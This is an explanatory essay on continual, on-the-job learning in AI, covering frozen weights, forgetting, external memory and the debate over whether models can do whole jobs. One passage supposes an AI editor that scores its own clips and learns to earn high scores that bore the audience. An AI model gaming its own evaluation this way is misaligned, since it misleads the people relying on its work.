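# Forecasts that continual, on-the-job learning will be the next leap in AI capability

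## Why deployed models stop learning, and what continual learning would add

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving from its own experience without losing the abilities it already has. People do it all their lives. By her second year at a firm, an accountant has learned which clients pay late and which forms the tax office sends back, and she still has the skills she arrived with. Most AI models in use in 2026 do not learn this way. Their developers stop training them before release, and nothing that happens in use afterward changes the models themselves.

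In 2025, people who build and follow AI began to argue about how much it matters that deployed models stop learning. In June the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" for language models. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 news article in Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later sided with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it looks. The argument depends on how developers build models and on the meaning of "continual learning", which researchers define in several ways.

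### Weights, training and release

A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights store the model's built-in knowledge and habits.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with further examples from a chosen field or with reinforcement learning (training by trial, in which actions that earn reward become more likely). The company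 then deploys the finished system for its own work or to customers.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes two phases common to almost all deep learning. In the first, an algorithm updates the network's weights. In the second, the weights stay constant while people use the network. A model in the second phase is called frozen. Telling a frozen chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights.

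Developers freeze deployed models partly to avoid the cost and complexity of continual updates, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that store skills outside the model. They also want to control what a model learns. Transformer points out that hostile users could teach a model to be racist if it updated on every piece of feedback. Enough updates from well-meaning users would probably also wear away its original training. A technical difficulty underlies both reasons: training on new material tends to damage a model's existing abilities.

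A frozen model can still adapt within a session. If a user gives it instructions or worked examples, it can follow them with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. The instructions and examples must fit in the context window, which is all the text the model can draw on while it writes an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens the window to "working memory", as distinct from the large body of data used in training. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens. A token is a chunk of text that averages about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models.

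A model retains what it learns from text in its context window only while the text stays there. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with a fresh context window. Anything that carries over has to be stored in external memory, meaning notes, files or databases outside the model that later sessions can read. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, its software has saved material from earlier chats in a database and can put it back into the window.

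### What counts as continual learning

A formal definition has to cover both places where a lesson can go, the weights and the store outside them. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of professional assignments, offer one for agents, meaning models that software equips to take actions and use tools. Let θ_n be the weights at learning step n, s_n whatever the system retains outside the weights, and e_n the experience available at that step, such as records of actions and their results, corrections and rewards. An update rule U_n turns these into the next state of the learner:

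$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

The rule may change θ, s or both. In a frozen model, θ_{n+1} = θ_n, so any learning must occur in s. The update should also improve later performance and preserve useful earlier abilities, so a system that only accumulates records has not learned by this definition.

This is a looser meaning of continual learning than the field used to have. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), classical research assumed that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the results are stored in the weights, and that the updates come from gradients (calculations of which way to adjust each weight to reduce error). In this research, tasks arrive one after another, and the learner must do well on all of them so far even though most of the earlier data is no longer available.

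Other definitions from 2026 require more. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers from UC Berkeley and elsewhere, defines continual learning as growing competence while the world changes, which includes new fields, facts that go out of date, and situations that the agent's own earlier actions have altered. By that definition, a system that forgets nothing can still fail if it keeps relying on an outdated fact, which the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing". *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) is stricter still, requiring the learner to operate without resets, to get no outside signal of which task it faces or when the task changes, and to update throughout deployment. A model that its developer retrains every few months fails the last condition, however good the retraining is. Forecasters who use different definitions can therefore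 disagree on whether a product learns continually even when they agree on how it works.

In the Berkeley group's test protocol, a learner goes through K stages in order, and R_{i,j} is its accuracy on stage j after i updates. Backward transfer measures how later learning affects earlier skills. It is the average of R_{K,j} − R_{j,j} over every stage except the last, where R_{K,j} is the accuracy on stage j at the end of the whole series and R_{j,j} is the accuracy just after training on that stage.

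If an agent gets 80% of invoices right just after learning how, and 50% after learning other jobs, invoices contribute −30 points. Forward transfer measures how much better the learner does on a stage it has not yet trained on than the original model did. It is the average of R_{j−1,j} − R_{0,j} over every stage j except the first, where 0 denotes the model before any update. A positive number means that experience of one job helps with the next, which is most of what employers pay for in an experienced worker.

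On-the-job learning is the narrower case in which e_n comes from the work that a deployed model does and the feedback it gets there.

### One instruction, four places to keep it

Suppose a client tells an agent on Monday how to format invoices: purchase-order number at the top, one line per building, tax shown separately, no logo. The agent redoes the invoice and the client approves it. When the client asks for another on Tuesday, what the agent does depends on where, if anywhere, Monday's instructions were stored.

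**(a) A plain session.** For the rest of Monday's session the agent gets the layout right, because the instruction is still in its context window. Neither θ nor s has changed when the session closes, so on Tuesday the agent produces its usual invoice, with the logo, and the client has to explain again.

**(b) A notes file** changes s but not θ. Claude Code, for example, starts every conversation by loading instructions the user wrote and notes Claude wrote itself based on corrections and preferences. On Tuesday the agent has the layout in its context. It may still get it wrong, since Anthropic warns that the model treats such notes as context, not as enforced settings. The agent also loses whatever nobody wrote down, such as the fact that the client wanted the logo removed because its scanner misreads it.

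Software can do the note-taking more systematically. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave frozen models an external memory that turns each episode into short, plain-language rules, using either a verdict of success or failure or an explicit correction. For both Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, the success rate started out the same with and without the memory. The rate without it stayed flat, while the rate with it rose as the memory filled. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, so they have a stake in the result.

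**(c) A small set of extra weights for this client.** The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a small block of trainable weights on top of a frozen model. Transformer compares it to sticking a note with one's own changes into a cookbook, and says one such block is about the size of a short phone video. For client c, the system now runs on θ + Δ_c. On Tuesday it loads Δ_c and gets the layout right without the instruction taking up room in the context window, and other clients are unaffected. But one instruction and one approved invoice are very little to train on, so a person or a program would probably have to generate more examples first. Google lets business customers tune Gemini models in this way, whereas Anthropic's own programming interface offered no fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) when the company wrote its glossary.

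**(d) An update to the shared model.** This changes θ for everybody. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one set of weights serves millions of users with different preferences and has no means of telling them apart. Unless training ties the layout to this client, it may appear on the invoices of firms that never asked for it. But tying it to the client stores one customer's private arrangements in the shared model, where another customer might extract them. This kind of update suits lessons that are good for everyone, such as asking about layout before drafting a client's first invoice. It also has to preserve the model's other abilities, which is hard to guarantee.

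### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

When an algorithm trains a network on invoices, it adjusts each weight to reduce errors on invoices. It does not account for the effect on other skills, such as French grammar, that depend on some of the same weights. The network can therefore lose old skills as it learns new ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989.

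In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with just 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as the model learned the next. When they mixed in practice examples of the old tasks, generated by a frozen copy of the model, the forgetting disappeared.

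That remedy needs spare capacity in the model's weights. Language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, and a small model that has trained for a very long time is nearly full. Marek and colleagues tried to improve the Spanish of two models. The one trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve without losing English, but the one trained on 17,000 could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Developers now train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheap to run. If the result holds for these models, the cheapest models to deploy have the least capacity to learn on the job.

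The evidence on whether bigger models forget less is mixed. One study reviewed by Hou and colleagues found that forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights. Marek and colleagues found the reverse when they compared models of different sizes that had reached the same quality in pre-training. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that developers already put large models through a series of very different training stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. That is a good reason to doubt that forgetting is catastrophic at scale, but it is weaker evidence against gradual forgetting. Another study in Hou and colleagues' review found that training on a sequence of new tasks degraded instruction-following, safety behaviour and general ability. Some of the measured damage is recoverable, because the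 model still has the knowledge but no longer handles the form of the task well.

Loss of plasticity is the opposite failure, in which a network that has learned many things in sequence becomes bad at learning the next one. Dohare and colleagues showed it by turning ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, into a long series of small problems, each requiring a network to tell two kinds of object apart. The problems did not get harder, but the networks went from up to 88% accuracy on early ones to doing about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, by the 2,000th. In a second experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk while the researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. The standard learning algorithm performed well until the first change, then got worse and worse. A modified algorithm that continually resets a tiny share of little-used units at random kept learning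 well in both experiments.

These were small networks, and Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study of large language models was too expensive. The essay treats the problem as less serious. It says that two common techniques, a penalty on large weights and layer normalization (which rescales the signals inside the network), reduce the loss of plasticity, and it mentions the view that abrupt switches between tasks exaggerate the problem. Dohare and colleagues also found that penalising large weights helped, but normalization made the loss of plasticity worse in their tests. How much plasticity a frontier language model would lose over years of daily updates is an open question.

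Retraining from scratch avoids both problems. A new network trained on old and new data together has no earlier skills to overwrite and no long training history to reduce its ability to learn. That is why retraining is, according to Dohare and colleagues, the most common way to take in substantial new data. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which nobody will spend to teach a model a new invoice layout. Developers have cheaper options for moderate changes. They routinely fine-tune existing models. One group covered in Hou and colleagues' review also continued pre-training models of up to 10 billion weights on new text mixed with a small share of the old, and the models lost almost nothing they had learned before.

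### Longer contexts, new versions and AI research

In case (a), a longer context window keeps the client's instruction available for more hours of work, but the instruction is still lost when the session ends. Accuracy and recall also fall as the window fills, an effect that Anthropic's *Context windows* calls "context rot". The line between cases (a) and (b) is not perfectly sharp, since a session that never closed, or whose text the software saved and reloaded every morning, would amount to case (b) with very long notes.

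New model versions are harder to classify under these definitions. The formula that Zhao and colleagues use allows experience from any source, including data that a developer supplies, so a company that releases an improved model twice a year arguably runs a slow continual learner. But that learner does not learn on the job, because the company chooses the data. If a client corrects an invoice, the model will keep producing the old version until the company collects the correction and trains on it.

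Continual learning also differs from AI that does AI research. Zhao and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for retained changes that improve how a system makes its further improvements, which in the formula means a better U_{n+1}. An agent could learn the invoice rules of a thousand clients with an update rule that never changes, and a frozen model could help design a better training method for its successor while retaining nothing between sessions except the files it worked on. Zhao and colleagues place continual learning and recursive self-improvement on one scale of five tiers. On the lowest tier, fixed rules decide what an agent learns from and when. On the highest, the agent chooses its own research problems and builds on its verified findings. They put current products such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex on the first tier, with signs of the second, where the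 agent decides what is worth keeping.

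## The argument that AI cannot do whole jobs without learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel's case for on-the-job learning began with his own editing work. In a June 2025 essay on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending over a hundred hours building small tools out of language models. He had the models rewrite automatic transcripts to read well and pick out clips worth posting, and he sometimes tried to write an essay with one passage by passage. Language models ought to do best at short, self-contained language tasks like these, but Patel scored them five out of ten. A new human editor might do no better in the first week but would improve with practice, while a frozen model does not improve from one session to the next.

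He generalised from this to office work as a whole, in four steps:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Language models do not do this from one session to the next.
3. Neither written instructions nor custom training makes up for it.
4. So models will take over many tasks, but they cannot work as employees, and most white-collar jobs stay with people.

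Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had said on the podcast that data on white-collar tasks is so easy to collect that we should expect AI to automate them within five years, even if progress stalled. Bricken's forecast assumes that, with enough recorded examples of a job, AI would not need to learn it by doing it.

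Patel compared teaching a model to teaching a child the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel imagined a teacher who instead sent each child away at the first mistake, wrote down what went wrong, and gave the notes to the next child, who had to play Charlie Parker's music from them without any practice. In Patel's view, no child would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became, and most users can teach a model only through instructions. Patel still held this view fourteen months later. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) imagined an endless queue of students adding to the same notes, and thought that no text would let the next one "just nail the saxophone from the first try".

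In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Patel's essay point by point and doubted its saxophone analogy. A model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes before its first attempt, and a user can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as needed. The student can also write programs, and Mowshowitz was confident that with enough work he could write one that has a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. His reply works best where someone can turn a lesson into a rule or a program, but Patel is worried about lessons that nobody manages to write down.

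### How much of a worker's value comes from learning

Mowshowitz agreed that employees learn on the job but thought Patel had underestimated the cost. Many employees bring their firm no net profit for years, and managers often hire with the fourth year in mind. An American doctor goes through college, four years of medical school and a residency that loses money and needs a subsidy. By that standard, a hundred hours is a small investment in an AI editor. Mowshowitz thought most companies were right not to invest more while models were improving so fast. Building specialised models would become more attractive if progress stalled, which is what Patel's 25% figure assumes.

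A good deal of human learning also happens before the job starts. Mowshowitz passed on an estimate from Claude Opus, which seemed reasonable to him, that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, and that a little less than half of the learning happens on the job. A language model's guess is poor evidence for the exact split. But if it is roughly right, more than half of workers' learning comes from schooling and courses, and developers already reproduce much of that by training a model before release.

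In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objected to measuring AI against people. He wrote that the industry has stopped trying to copy human intelligence and is improving the systems it has as fast as it can, which he compared to giving up on building a bird and turning the Wright brothers' invention into a Boeing 737. He expected language model systems to learn continually, though not in the way humans do, and thought further scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special breakthrough. He also doubted that replacing workers one for one is the right goal, since AI may be more valuable as a help to them.

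Mowshowitz made a similar point about models stuck at their 2025 level. He thought that, over time, firms would build their work around what the models can do rather than give up because the models don't fit "human-shaped holes". If Lambert and Mowshowitz are right, Patel's first three steps could all be true and AI could still change the economy a great deal without doing any whole job.

Patel's experience may also be unrepresentative, since he edits for one channel and to his own taste. Mowshowitz considered him a 99th-percentile performer whose work is probably harder to automate than most, and thought that most white-collar hours are much less bespoke. Patel later wrote that everyone does a hundred things a day that need judgment and context learned on the job, and that these differ between people and from day to day. The 25% figure depends mostly on how much of an ordinary office job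 requires such local knowledge, and neither of them had data on that.

### Why agents fail at long tasks

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's essay, including that learning on the job is useful, but he thought something else was holding AI back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, agents writing software on their own could not match a person given three hours. Greenblatt thought this was because they were bad at acting as agents, or were simply confused. Three hours is too short to learn much on the job, so a lack of learning could hardly be the cause.

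Evidence so far supports Greenblatt on this point. Frozen models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress did not require models to keep learning after release, and it has been faster than some careful forecasts predicted. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a mid-January forecast of the length of software task that AI can complete half the time. By early March, the forecaster considered it clearly too conservative.

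A day-long task is still much easier for a newcomer than a job is. Whoever sets the task has to describe it well enough for an outsider to finish it, which removes the need for most of the local knowledge that Patel's editors rely on. Success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of how useful an agent would be in its sixth month on a job. As AI overcomes other obstacles, the lack of on-the-job learning should account for more of the remaining gap.

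In December 2025, Patel admitted that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. He had expected general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning to be enough, but models acquired all of these without automating most jobs. He expects that by 2030 models will have made significant progress on continual learning, and people will again discover that something else is missing. This weakens the idea that learning on the job is *the* gap between AI and employees.

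### Training every skill in advance

Developers can work around the lack of on-the-job learning by training skills into models before release. An industry sells practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that building in skills by hand is pointless if models will soon direct their own learning on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence is not close. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

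Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that classifying images is a textbook problem for deep learning and that "we could easily train for that". Patel did not dispute this, but he thought it would not be worth building a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, then another for the lab's next small task. A human assistant needs a few spoken corrections and can apply them to the next batch.

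A training effort that costs C and serves n uses adds C/n to the cost of each use. For writing a standard contract or fixing a common software bug, n can be in the billions, so the added cost is close to zero. For one lab's slides, n may be a few thousand, so the added cost per use is much higher.

The first half of Patel's dilemma is too strong, because even if models could learn on the job, it would be cheaper to build in common skills once than to have every copy learn them for every customer. Patel granted this for tools like browsers and terminals, but thought people underrate how many skills are specific to one company. Building in skills by hand is also weak evidence of what AI companies expect, since a company that expected on-the-job learning in two years would still want to sell spreadsheet skills until then.

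The second half of the argument also has a gap. Some people expect hand-trained models to become superhuman AI researchers that would then work out how to learn from experience. Patel found it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for the better part of a century. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, answered that the models would only have to speed up ordinary research, for instance by coding, analysing results and suggesting follow-up experiments. Kokotajlo seems right, because a tool can help people find something that it lacks itself. Today's lack of on-the-job learning therefore does not settle how far off human-level AI is. How much the models would speed up research is a separate question.

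### A shortfall in degree

Patel argued that custom training differs in kind from what his editors do. They noticed small things and thought about what the audience liked, without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their work. Greenblatt disagreed. His best guess was that people mostly learn at work by noticing, from a colleague or from the result, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning has the same structure, and a developer could in principle use both kinds of feedback. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company had yet packaged this as an easy-to-use feature.

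On this view, AI is worse than people at two things. One is sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per example or attempt. The other is judging its own work in a way that stays accurate as it trains to score well. For example, an AI editor that scores its own clips might learn to make clips that earn high scores but bore the audience. Human editors can also misjudge their work, but they usually don't repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

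Patel argues that AI models need far more data than people do to learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he estimated that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, and so takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel called this close to a million-fold difference, though at ten trillion tokens it would be 50,000-fold. Teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Even counting their 16 years of prior physical experience, they need a thousand to ten thousand times less data than self-driving cars did.

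Simply making models bigger would not close a gap of that size. The scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model gives a language model's prediction error L in terms of its number of weights N and its training tokens D:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the error that scaling cannot remove. The fitted exponents are α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. When a developer splits its computing budget optimally between weights and data, the weights term is about β/α ≈ 0.82 times the data term. With infinitely many weights, the weights term would vanish, and the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. The model could then reach the same error with 1.82^(1/0.28), or roughly 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

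However, the law describes learning to predict text from scratch. An employer cares how many corrections a trained model needs before it gets the invoices right, and that number could fall much faster. Greenblatt thinks sample efficiency is improving, because AI companies have strong incentives to raise it and smarter models seem to learn more from each example. But he concedes that there is no great public evidence of substantial recent gains in the training algorithms. Patel finds it unclear whether efficiency has improved much in recent years, and credits most of the progress to more and better data.

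Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs around 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. Developers had already reached training runs of 10^26 operations, which would correspond to more than 300 lifetimes. If an AI could learn as efficiently as the best people while using no more computation than a brain, it would quickly become vastly superhuman on existing hardware. No such AI exists, so AI systems must need more examples than people or more computation for each one. Greenblatt therefore expects companies to automate AI research before their models learn as well as the best people. They would make up the difference with huge amounts of practice and computing power, and by training a skill once and deploying it many times.

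By June 2026, Patel had moved partway towards this view. He wrote that a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, but an AI can do this and spread the cost over billions of sessions. He took the AI companies' rising revenue as a sign that training AIs on common tasks this way is enormously valuable. How much of a job this training leaves uncovered depends on the job. He thought software engineers face problems every day that are far from anything in the training data, and he was willing to bet that overall demand for them would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. This is a concession, because the previous December he had written that no set of built-in skills could automate even a single job. He still claims that AIs that rely only on written notes between sessions cannot do whole jobs as well as people.

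### The economic evidence in 2026

If frozen models could replace whole workers, the effect should appear first in software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's records to see when each started using an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools (autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents), developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

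Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage, X, with human effort, H. A simplified version of one stage is:

$$Y = \left(aX^{\rho} + (1-a)H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

They estimate an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), of 0.25, which makes ρ = −3. Extra code is therefore a very poor substitute for human review. If both inputs start at 1 and count equally, multiplying X by 2.8 while H stays the same raises Y by 24%, and infinite X would raise it by just 26%.

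New apps have become more common in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of apps in their first three months has not grown in any of them. The additional apps may be bad, or people may be slow to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. The study also leaves out software that firms build for internal use, where gains could be larger.

AI's effects are less visible in the wider economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper that mostly reflects evidence up to June, reports that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI's effects on jobs look small and mixed, and its effects on aggregate productivity look small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated in November that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6%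 together with the accompanying rise in share prices. Those figures measure spending on AI and exclude the benefits of using it. Furman sees signs that using AI has raised productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February the more optimistic view that firms had reached the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which they first put effort into reorganising around a new technology and only later benefit from it. US productivity growth had doubled in 2025, but Carollo and colleagues think the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

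Patel attributes AI's weak effects to a lack of ability, and has called the appeal to slow adoption "cope". Borrowing an example from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he argued that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy at once, and that a true AI worker should be easier to take on than any person. It could read a firm's entire message history in minutes, and the firm would know it was good because it would be a copy of a proven worker. Companies pay knowledge workers tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel reasoned in December 2025 that they would be spending trillions on AI if it could do that work, and that AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude short.

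The opposing view is that a firm has to change before it can use a new technology well. The standard example is the electric motor, which came into factories whose machines were arranged around a large central engine and its belts. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate that electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign. Firms can also be slow to make good use of much simpler tools. A software engineer commenting under Mowshowitz's post described companies that cannot use a spreadsheet well enough to predict when their warehouse will run out of parts.

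The software results fit both accounts. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that the findings reflect workflows from before AI, which supports the slow-adoption account. But he also said that AI can clear bottlenecks unless technical or institutional knowledge defines the process. Employees pick up institutional knowledge on the job, so this exception is close to Patel's point. Part of the gap has a cause that learning would not fix. By design, autonomous agents cannot release software directly, so the 30% rise in releases comes from the other tools.

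Patel's comparison with immigrants is also weaker than it seems. New employees, including immigrants, step into roles that firms designed for people, with a manager, a login and someone who answers for their mistakes. A firm would have to create most of that for an AI with the same knowledge. But trillions of dollars in possible savings give firms a strong reason to do so quickly, and the longer they fail to, the more plausible Patel's explanation becomes.

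### Telling a missing ability from slow adoption

National statistics cannot decide the matter, because both explanations predict small effects today. A comparison within one job could. Suppose that a competent newcomer scores H_0 on the job's tasks in the first week and H_6 after six months, and that an AI agent, allowed to keep its notes or updates, scores A_0 and A_6. The agent's shortfall at six months then splits into two parts:

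$$H_6 - A_6 = (H_0 - A_0) + \left[(H_6 - H_0) - (A_6 - A_0)\right]$$

The round brackets contain the difference in starting ability, and the square brackets contain the difference in learning. In an invented example, the newcomer improves from 60 to 90 and the agent from 75 to 78. The agent ends 12 points behind because its 27-point deficit in learning outweighs its 15-point head start. Patel's argument would be correct for that job, even though a test on the first day would have favoured the AI. If the agent had started at 40, a weaker model would be the main problem and Greenblatt's diagnosis would fit better. If the agent matched the employee at six months but firms kept hiring people, slow adoption would be the likely reason.

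An agent's total score doesn't show how much it learned on the job. A speaker at AI Engineer (2026), an industry conference, pointed out that a system can earn the highest total score just because it started out stronger. Its gain from experience is the difference between its score when it keeps its experience and its score when it is reset between tasks. The tasks have to be hard enough to leave the system room to improve, and to test Patel's claim they also have to depend on knowledge that only the workplace can supply. Neither Patel nor his critics have based their arguments on a measurement like this over months in a real office.

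Some evidence that is easier to get will come from the market. If slow adoption is the obstacle, new firms built around AI from the start should do far better than established ones. If missing ability is the obstacle, new firms will face much the same limits, and the people they still employ will mostly do work that depends on local knowledge. Patel's bet on software engineers will not help much in deciding between these explanations, since either could keep them employed in 2028.

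The ease of changing suppliers is a better sign of how much agents learn on the job. Patel noted in August 2026 that nothing stops him from starting a software project with OpenAI's Codex, continuing in Cursor, a rival coding tool, and finishing with Claude Code. If agents were accumulating much knowledge of a job, switching would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new intern. Such easy switching suggests that agents retain little at present, although it may also mean that they keep what they learn in files that any other agent can read.

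## Whether notes and long contexts can stand in for learning

If an agent can learn a whole job by keeping notes in files, frozen weights are a minor handicap. Developers would need to improve notes, search and context length, which they are already doing. If files cannot hold what an experienced employee knows, AI workers will not arrive until developers can safely update weights after release.

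### Better notes, and models that learn to write them

The notes file in the invoice example is the simplest kind of external memory. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a paper on training agents to consolidate their memory between tasks, describes more elaborate kinds. Mem0 extracts individual facts and preferences from conversations, such as a client's dislike of logos. Agent Workflow Memory saves the steps of successful attempts as templates, so its store grows only when the agent encounters a new kind of task. ReasoningBank keeps the reasoning and key decisions behind past attempts, which preserves more detail but takes up much more of the context window.

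Researchers have also begun to optimise notes much as developers optimise weights. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, describes SkillOpt, which edits a written procedure and validates each edit, and SkillAlpha, which learns how to make such edits and judges them by how well an agent then performs. This weakens Patel's saxophone analogy, in which each student inherits whatever the last one wrote, because a model that trains on the results of its notes can learn what the next reader needs.

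Good notes already save agents a lot of work. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes a system for business agents in which a curator turns each finished task into an indexed record. Before writing the record, the curator can probe the environment, for example to find which column links two tables. On the APEX benchmark, the system beat the baseline in all 18 comparisons, and the average number of calls per task fell from 30–72 to 14–28. Probing helped in five of six test environments. It helped most when the original attempt had left something unresolved, because the record could then include exactly what the next agent should run, instead of only what had failed.

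### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that notes and long contexts solve only a smaller problem than the one that matters. He thinks people who discuss language models treat continual learning as a way to avoid losing track of information. He is concerned with learners that build new knowledge on top of old and work out things nobody showed them. His examples are AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends 20 years in a new career. He thinks no system of notes could make a 15-year-old the equal of a 35-year-old expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

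Language models owe much of their ability to pre-training, which teaches them to imitate people by predicting the next token of human writing. Byrnes argues that a model that imitates people well still won't imitate how they keep learning throughout their lives. In a hypothetical example, a deep Q network, a program that learns Atari games by trial and error and changes its weights as it plays, learns Breakout from scratch over a million moves while a second network trains to predict each move. If the developer then freezes the second network's weights and lets it play on, Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving for another ten million moves until it plays in ways the first network never did.

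His reason is that the teacher stores what it learns in weights that keep changing, and the imitator has nowhere comparable to put it. Let w_t be the teacher's weights at step t, x_t what it observes, and a_t its move:

$$w_{t+1} = u(w_t, x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(w_t, x_t)$$

By step t, the weights are the product of t updates, each of which builds on the last. The frozen imitator has a single fixed function T, and has to work out the same move from the record of the game:

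$$a_t \approx T(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

After ten million moves, T would have to reproduce the effect of ten million updates within its own calculations. An ideal imitator that could search every possible program would find the teacher's learning algorithm and run it, but a real network can only find the closest function it is able to compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out by changing the weights, which is learning rather than imitation.

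Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But Byrnes thinks it can't imitate the month of study in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a field that is missing from the training data.

Byrnes limits the claim. He accepts that in-context learning can reproduce a small number of weight updates, so a model might match what a sealed group of human geniuses would achieve in a minute, though not in a century. He warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He takes no position on whether the best models, which also go through reinforcement learning, still get most of their ability from imitation. The argument doesn't cover a system that repeatedly gathers data and fine-tunes itself, because its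 learning would come from the training loop. He expects somebody to invent real continual learning sooner or later.

### Whether a frozen model can teach itself by writing

The main reply in the comments was that a model does not have to do all its learning in one step. It writes one token at a time and reads each token back, so it can write out an explanation of a new idea and then use it. Reinforcement learning can reward it for writing notes that help later. One commenter saw no great difference in principle between updating a model's weights and adding to the calculations it stores for the text in its context, since both change how it handles the next token.

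Byrnes answered by imagining a model trained on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it would fail at tricky questions that go beyond the books. Nobody can follow a passage on eigenvectors without already understanding matrices, and a language model has little room to build up that understanding. It processes text in a fixed number of layers, each building on the one below, and a lower layer cannot use what a higher layer worked out about earlier words. The model therefore reads the books again "with fresh eyes" for every token it writes. Byrnes thinks its own notes would not help, because they amount to a few more pages of textbook. A student with the same books would need weeks, but she would come to understand them because her brain would change as she studied.

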